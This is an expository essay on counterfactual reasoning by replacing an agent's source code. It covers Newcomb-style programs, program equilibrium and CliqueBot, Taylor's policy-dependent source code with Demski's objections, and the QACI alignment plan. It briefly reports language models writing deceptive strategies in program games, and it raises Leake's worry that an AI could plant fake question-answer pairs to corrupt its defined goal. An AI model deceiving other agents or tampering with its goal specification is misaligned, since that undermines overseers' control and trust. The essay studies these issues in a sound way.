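In the next version of the prediction program, the agent A is a piece of text stored in the variable `source`. It takes both boxes if x, the amount in the open box, is more than 1,000. The predictor doesn't run this text. It forecasts 1 if the text is exactly the original and 2 if it is anything else:

```
1  source = "if x > 1000 then return 2, otherwise return 1"
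2  if source is "if x > 1000 then return 2, otherwise return 1" then forecast = 1
3  otherwise forecast = 2
4  if forecast is 1 then box = 1000000
5  otherwise box = 0
6  a = interpret(source) with x = 1000
7  if a is 2 then return box + 1000
8  otherwise return box
```

Source replacement is now the same as fixing the variable `source`, so it is as well defined as any other intervention on a variable:

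| Text in `source` | forecast | a | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| `return 1` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `return 2` | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

The original agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000. Replacing its source code with `return 1` leaves its action unchanged, but the world program now returns 0. Anyone who used this replacement to calculate the agent's payoff from taking one box would be wrong by 1,000,000 and would conclude that taking both boxes is better.

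Replacing every instance of the agent's text, as reavowed suggests, doesn't solve this. The text also appears on line 2, as the predictor's copy for comparison. If we replace it there as well, whatever we insert matches the predictor's copy. Then `return 1` gives 1,000,000 and `return 2` gives 1,001,000, so taking both boxes still looks better. The text on line 2 isn't an agent, because nothing runs it, but a search for matching text finds it anyway.

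The agent can also run into this trouble when it evaluates its own options. Suppose the original text is a procedure that tries `return 1` and `return 2` on line 1 and picks the better one. It calculates 0 and 1,000, so it takes both boxes. But the real predictor recognises the procedure's text and fills the closed box, so the program returns 1,001,000. The agent gets this payoff by luck, since neither of its calculations gave that figure.

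This predictor is arguably unfair, because it rewards a text and not a choice. In an interview with Oesterheld, Filan imagines somebody who punches anyone using a particular decision theory and gives everyone else a million dollars. Oesterheld says most people would agree that the outcome should depend on what the agent does and not on which theory it runs, but thinks this condition isn't enough. The condition excludes the text-reading predictor, but a predictor that looks only at behaviour can also treat two replacements differently.

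### Choosing a replacement

Suppose the predictor holds a rehearsal. It runs the agent's text with 50 in the open box and assumes that the agent will do the same in the real game, where the open box contains 1,000. Lines 2 and 3 become:

```
forecast = interpret(source) with x = 50
```

The original agent takes one box in both cases and gets 1,000,000. There are several ways to replace it with an agent that takes both boxes in the real game:

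| Replacement | New text | forecast | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant program | `return 2` | 2 | 1,000 |
| One-character edit | `if x > 1000 then return 2, otherwise return 2` | 2 | 1,000 |
| Another one-character edit | `if x ≥ 1000 then return 2, otherwise return 1` | 1 | 1,001,000 |
| Original with one exception | `if x is 1000 then return 2, otherwise` followed by the original | 1 | 1,001,000 |

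All four agents take both boxes in the actual choice, but two of them get less than the original agent and two get more. So the question "What would happen if the agent took both boxes?" has no single answer here, although each altered program gives a definite result.

A constant program is easy to write and certain to halt, but it changes what the agent does in every other situation and removes the agent's thinking. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat because some of its actions take more computation than others. A constant program would produce little heat, so inserting one would hide the danger.

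A small edit keeps most of the agent's source code, but the rehearsal depends on how the edit changes the agent's behaviour, which can't be measured by counting characters. The table contains two edits of the same size with opposite effects. The size of an edit also depends on the programming language.

The replacement reavowed chose, the original code with one exception, changes the agent's behaviour as little as possible. With this predictor, it has the same result as fixing the variable `a` to 2, because the rehearsal never reaches the exception. If the predictor ran the agent with 1,000 in the open box, the exception would change the forecast too, and the program would return 1,000, as it does under the override. This is sensible because the forecast changes only if the predictor runs the agent in the situation the exception covers.

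Still, an agent with a single exception is strange. If the agent really did take both boxes, the most likely reason might be that it had a lower threshold or was greedy in general, in which case it might also have taken both in rehearsal. The exception doesn't help with the text-reading predictor either, unless we leave the original text unchanged when testing the action the agent already takes. An engineer can do that after running the program once, but an agent that is still deciding can't, because it doesn't yet know which action it will take.

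### Program equilibrium

In some games, the players actually choose which program to insert. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit programs that move on their behalf. The paper starts from John von Neumann's point that a program can be both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each program can therefore compare the other players' texts with its own before it moves.

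A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could get more by submitting a different program while the others stay the same. Checking for an equilibrium is therefore a series of source replacements. Take the prisoner's dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein's 80% example, with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. If the opponent submits CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own exact text, the player's options include:

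| Player's program | Player's move | CliqueBot's move | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |

No program does better against CliqueBot than CliqueBot itself, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. The program that always cooperates makes the same move as CliqueBot but gets 2 less, much as `return 1` did with the text-reading predictor. Here, though, the player needs to know about the lower payoff, because the player would really be submitting a different text. The payoff from cooperating in this game depends on which program the player submits to do it.

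Tennenholtz extends the result to any game in which the players move once. A player's threat point is the highest payoff the player can be sure of getting when the others try to minimize it. Any outcome that gives every player at least their threat point can come from a program equilibrium. Every player submits the same program, which lists what each of them should do and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for that player.

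In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's threat point is 1. The common program could tell one player to cooperate and the other to toss a coin between cooperating and defecting. The first player then averages 1 and the second 2.5, which is unfair but still an equilibrium, because neither gains by submitting a different program. Mutual defection also remains possible, because *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that any equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit its moves as constant programs.

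These equilibria are fragile because they depend on exact text. Oesterheld points out in the interview that one player might write "cooperate if the programs are equal, otherwise defect" and another "defect if the programs are different, otherwise cooperate". Both express the same rule, but the programs defect against each other. Filan adds that the programs also behave differently, since each cooperates with a text that the other defects against, so comparing behaviour instead of text doesn't immediately make them equivalent.

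Looser text tests can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. The winner, as far as Oesterheld remembers, contained the right words and defected anyway. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

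According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that simulate their opponents respond identically to two programs that behave the same. Against such an opponent, it matters much less which cooperating program a player submits, so it makes more sense to ask what follows from cooperating.

Program equilibrium also lacks a requirement that functional decision theorists want, that the two programs change together. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) observes that two programs may be identical in equilibrium, but they need not have been identical if one player had chosen differently. When the player in the table switches to another program, the opponent still has CliqueBot. If both programs had to change together, the player would get 2 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting.

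### Policy-dependent source code

Jessica Taylor, who has written about the same puzzle on LessWrong, argues that an agent with a different action would have had a different program all along. In Taylor's example, a robot reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Taylor's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deterministic program's text settles its policy, which is the full list of what it would do after any series of observations.
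2. The robot's text is A, and a robot with this text takes X after reading it.
3. A robot that took Y in that situation would have a different policy.
4. It would therefore have a different text, such as B.
5. So if it read its own text correctly, it would have read B and not A.

The robot's question therefore contains a mistake. The robot asks what would happen if its action changed while its text and the reading of that text stayed the same, but the text determines the action. The robot should instead imagine a world in which its text was B.

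The first four steps are hard to dispute if the robot is deterministic. The fifth assumes that the robot reads its own text correctly, which it might not. If somebody showed a robot with text B a copy of A, it could read A and still take Y. This doesn't restore the original question, because the robot's text is still B.

Taylor accepts that, on this account, the source code a robot reads at the start depends on everything it would do afterwards, although we normally assume that an agent's later choices can't affect its earlier observations. This makes problems harder to analyse, but it also lets a robot that can prove that source code A takes action X still consider action Y, because it supposes that its source code would then be B. The robot therefore doesn't need to "play chicken" or search for proofs in a special order.

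Reasoning from a changed present to a changed past is called backtracking. An ordinary do-operation avoids it by leaving everything upstream of the changed variable as it was. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) treats backtracking and interventional reasoning as suited to different tasks. Backtracking is useful in diagnosis, which asks what must have been different for a machine to behave differently. Taylor uses it for decisions, where it is more controversial.

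Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar point by analyzing language. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can refer to one fixed algorithm or to whichever algorithm the agent has in the world under discussion, just as "the winner of the race" can refer to the person who actually won or to whoever would have won. The flexible reading only requires us to imagine an agent with a different algorithm, which is possible, whereas the fixed reading requires us to imagine that an algorithm returns something it doesn't.

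Kocurek argues that the flexible reading gives functional decision theorists the answers they want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking example, and suits most people, who don't know their own algorithms. The reading fails for an agent that stays certain of its algorithm even when it supposes a different output. Kocurek thinks it may be reasonable to assume that artificial agents that can read their source code are like this. Taylor's robot is a counterexample of a kind, because it knows that its text is A but gives up that belief when it imagines taking Y. An agent can know a fact without holding it fixed in every supposition. For example, someone who knows that she is in London can still work out where she would be if she had caught her flight.

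### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, raised two objections in a discussion with Taylor. One is that the contradiction only moves further back. If the robot's code had been B, that would contradict the fact that its programmers wrote A. Taylor replies that the programmers would then have written B, because something earlier was different. This chain of differences ends in a different random event, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or a different position for the robot in the world. The account contains no contradiction at any point, but Taylor admits that the theory isn't worked out.

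Demski's other objection is that these worlds may not be useful even if they are consistent. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always gives a reward of 10, and going right, which gives 5. After long experience, it goes left every time. To consider going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world with such a program might be very different from the real one.

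To use invented numbers, suppose the agent believes that going right yields 100 in 10% of the worlds containing such a program and 5 in the rest. Going right then has an average value of 14.5, more than the alternative's 10. The agent goes right but gets only 5, because the real world is not one of those where going right yields 100. Replacing its program while keeping the rest of the world fixed would have given the correct comparison, 5 against 10.

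Taylor answers that other approaches also have to imagine something strange. If the agent is known to maximise its payoff and left is obviously better, it is stranger to imagine the same maximising program going right than to imagine the agent having a different program. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to learn that it isn't a pure maximiser.

Demski responds with a series of programs that each contain an exception. Program N goes right when it has played at least N turns and has gone right in no more than 1/N of them. If about a tenth of these programs are in worlds with very high payoffs, one of the first ten or so probably is. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it might imitate that program and go right, so it would never settle on going left. Demski acknowledges that the argument is loose.

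Taylor conceded that the imagined worlds could be harmfully strange, and compared this problem to the smoking lesion, where an agent gives up a harmless pleasure because choosing it would be bad news. Demski found the proposal more plausible by the end but still expected it to fail because of this problem.

The objection is strong. If a different program is evidence of a different world, the agent can end up choosing an action because it would be good news about the agent's origins. But if we change the program and hold its history fixed, we get a world whose programmers wrote A and whose robot contains B. That world program runs without trouble, but no ordinary run would produce it, just as no ordinary run of GCC would produce the mixtures of variables that Zeller created. Anyone who replaces the source code has to choose how far back the change goes, and consistency alone allows either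 choice.

### Making the change as small as possible

In the discussion of Taylor's proposal, a commenter who had worked on causal probabilistic programming suggested a simpler rule, under which the agent's code in the imagined world is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. A causal programming language can make this change while keeping the rest of the program the same, including its random draws. Taylor agreed that this is one way to make source code depend on policy, and that it minimises the change to the code.

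OmegaC could do this to the rehearsal program by using `do` to put the exception into `source`. It would then recompute the forecast and the choice from the new text and get 1,001,000. The programmers who wrote the agent would be unchanged. But as another commenter pointed out, if something caused the agent to have its program, something about that cause must have been different for the program to differ. The language lets the user leave out that difference without justifying the omission.

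Taylor also warned that inserting special cases could be a foolish way to imagine a different choice. In a thought experiment called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. An agent that imagines crossing because of an arbitrary exception in its code may be imagining a crossing for a bad reason, and so avoid a bridge it could have crossed safely for a good one. When asked which alternative program to use, Taylor replied that the choice doesn't matter in most problems and that we can assume a particular family of programs in some others, but that it remains a theoretical problem.

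### Replacing a question instead of an agent

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a plan for giving an AI a mathematically defined goal, avoids some of these difficulties by replacing data instead of a program. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics from the bottom up, and Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* explains the plan through a conversation between fictional characters.

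The basic operation uses two blocks of data on a computer, one containing a question and the other containing the answer that somebody later wrote. In a mathematical model of the world, we replace the question with a different one, run the model forward, and read from the answer block what the person would have written.

For example, suppose a file contains "What is 12 times 12?" and an hour later another file contains "144". Replacing the question with "What is 13 times 13?" should change the answer to "169". This replacement changes only the question, so we don't have to choose among programs that all do the same thing or suppose that the person reasons differently.

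Finding the file is the hard part, because a particle-level model of the world contains no filenames. Leake therefore needs a description of where the question is and how the particles of a disk or memory chip represent its bits. Many descriptions could fit, but requiring the question to come before the answer, and the answer before the AI, excludes some of them.

Leake also worries that the AI, or aliens, could fill the future with fake question-answer pairs that are easier to find than the real one. The proposed remedy is to locate the first instance of the AI and consider only pairs from before it. This excludes later fakes, but it requires finding the AI's program in the world as well.

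Even the right file may not be the only record of the question. If the person remembers writing "What is 12 times 12?" or has a second copy on paper, they could notice that the replaced file doesn't match. They might then answer "Who changed my file?" instead of "169". To avoid this, somebody could replace the question before the person sees it, or use a question of random data that nobody would remember.
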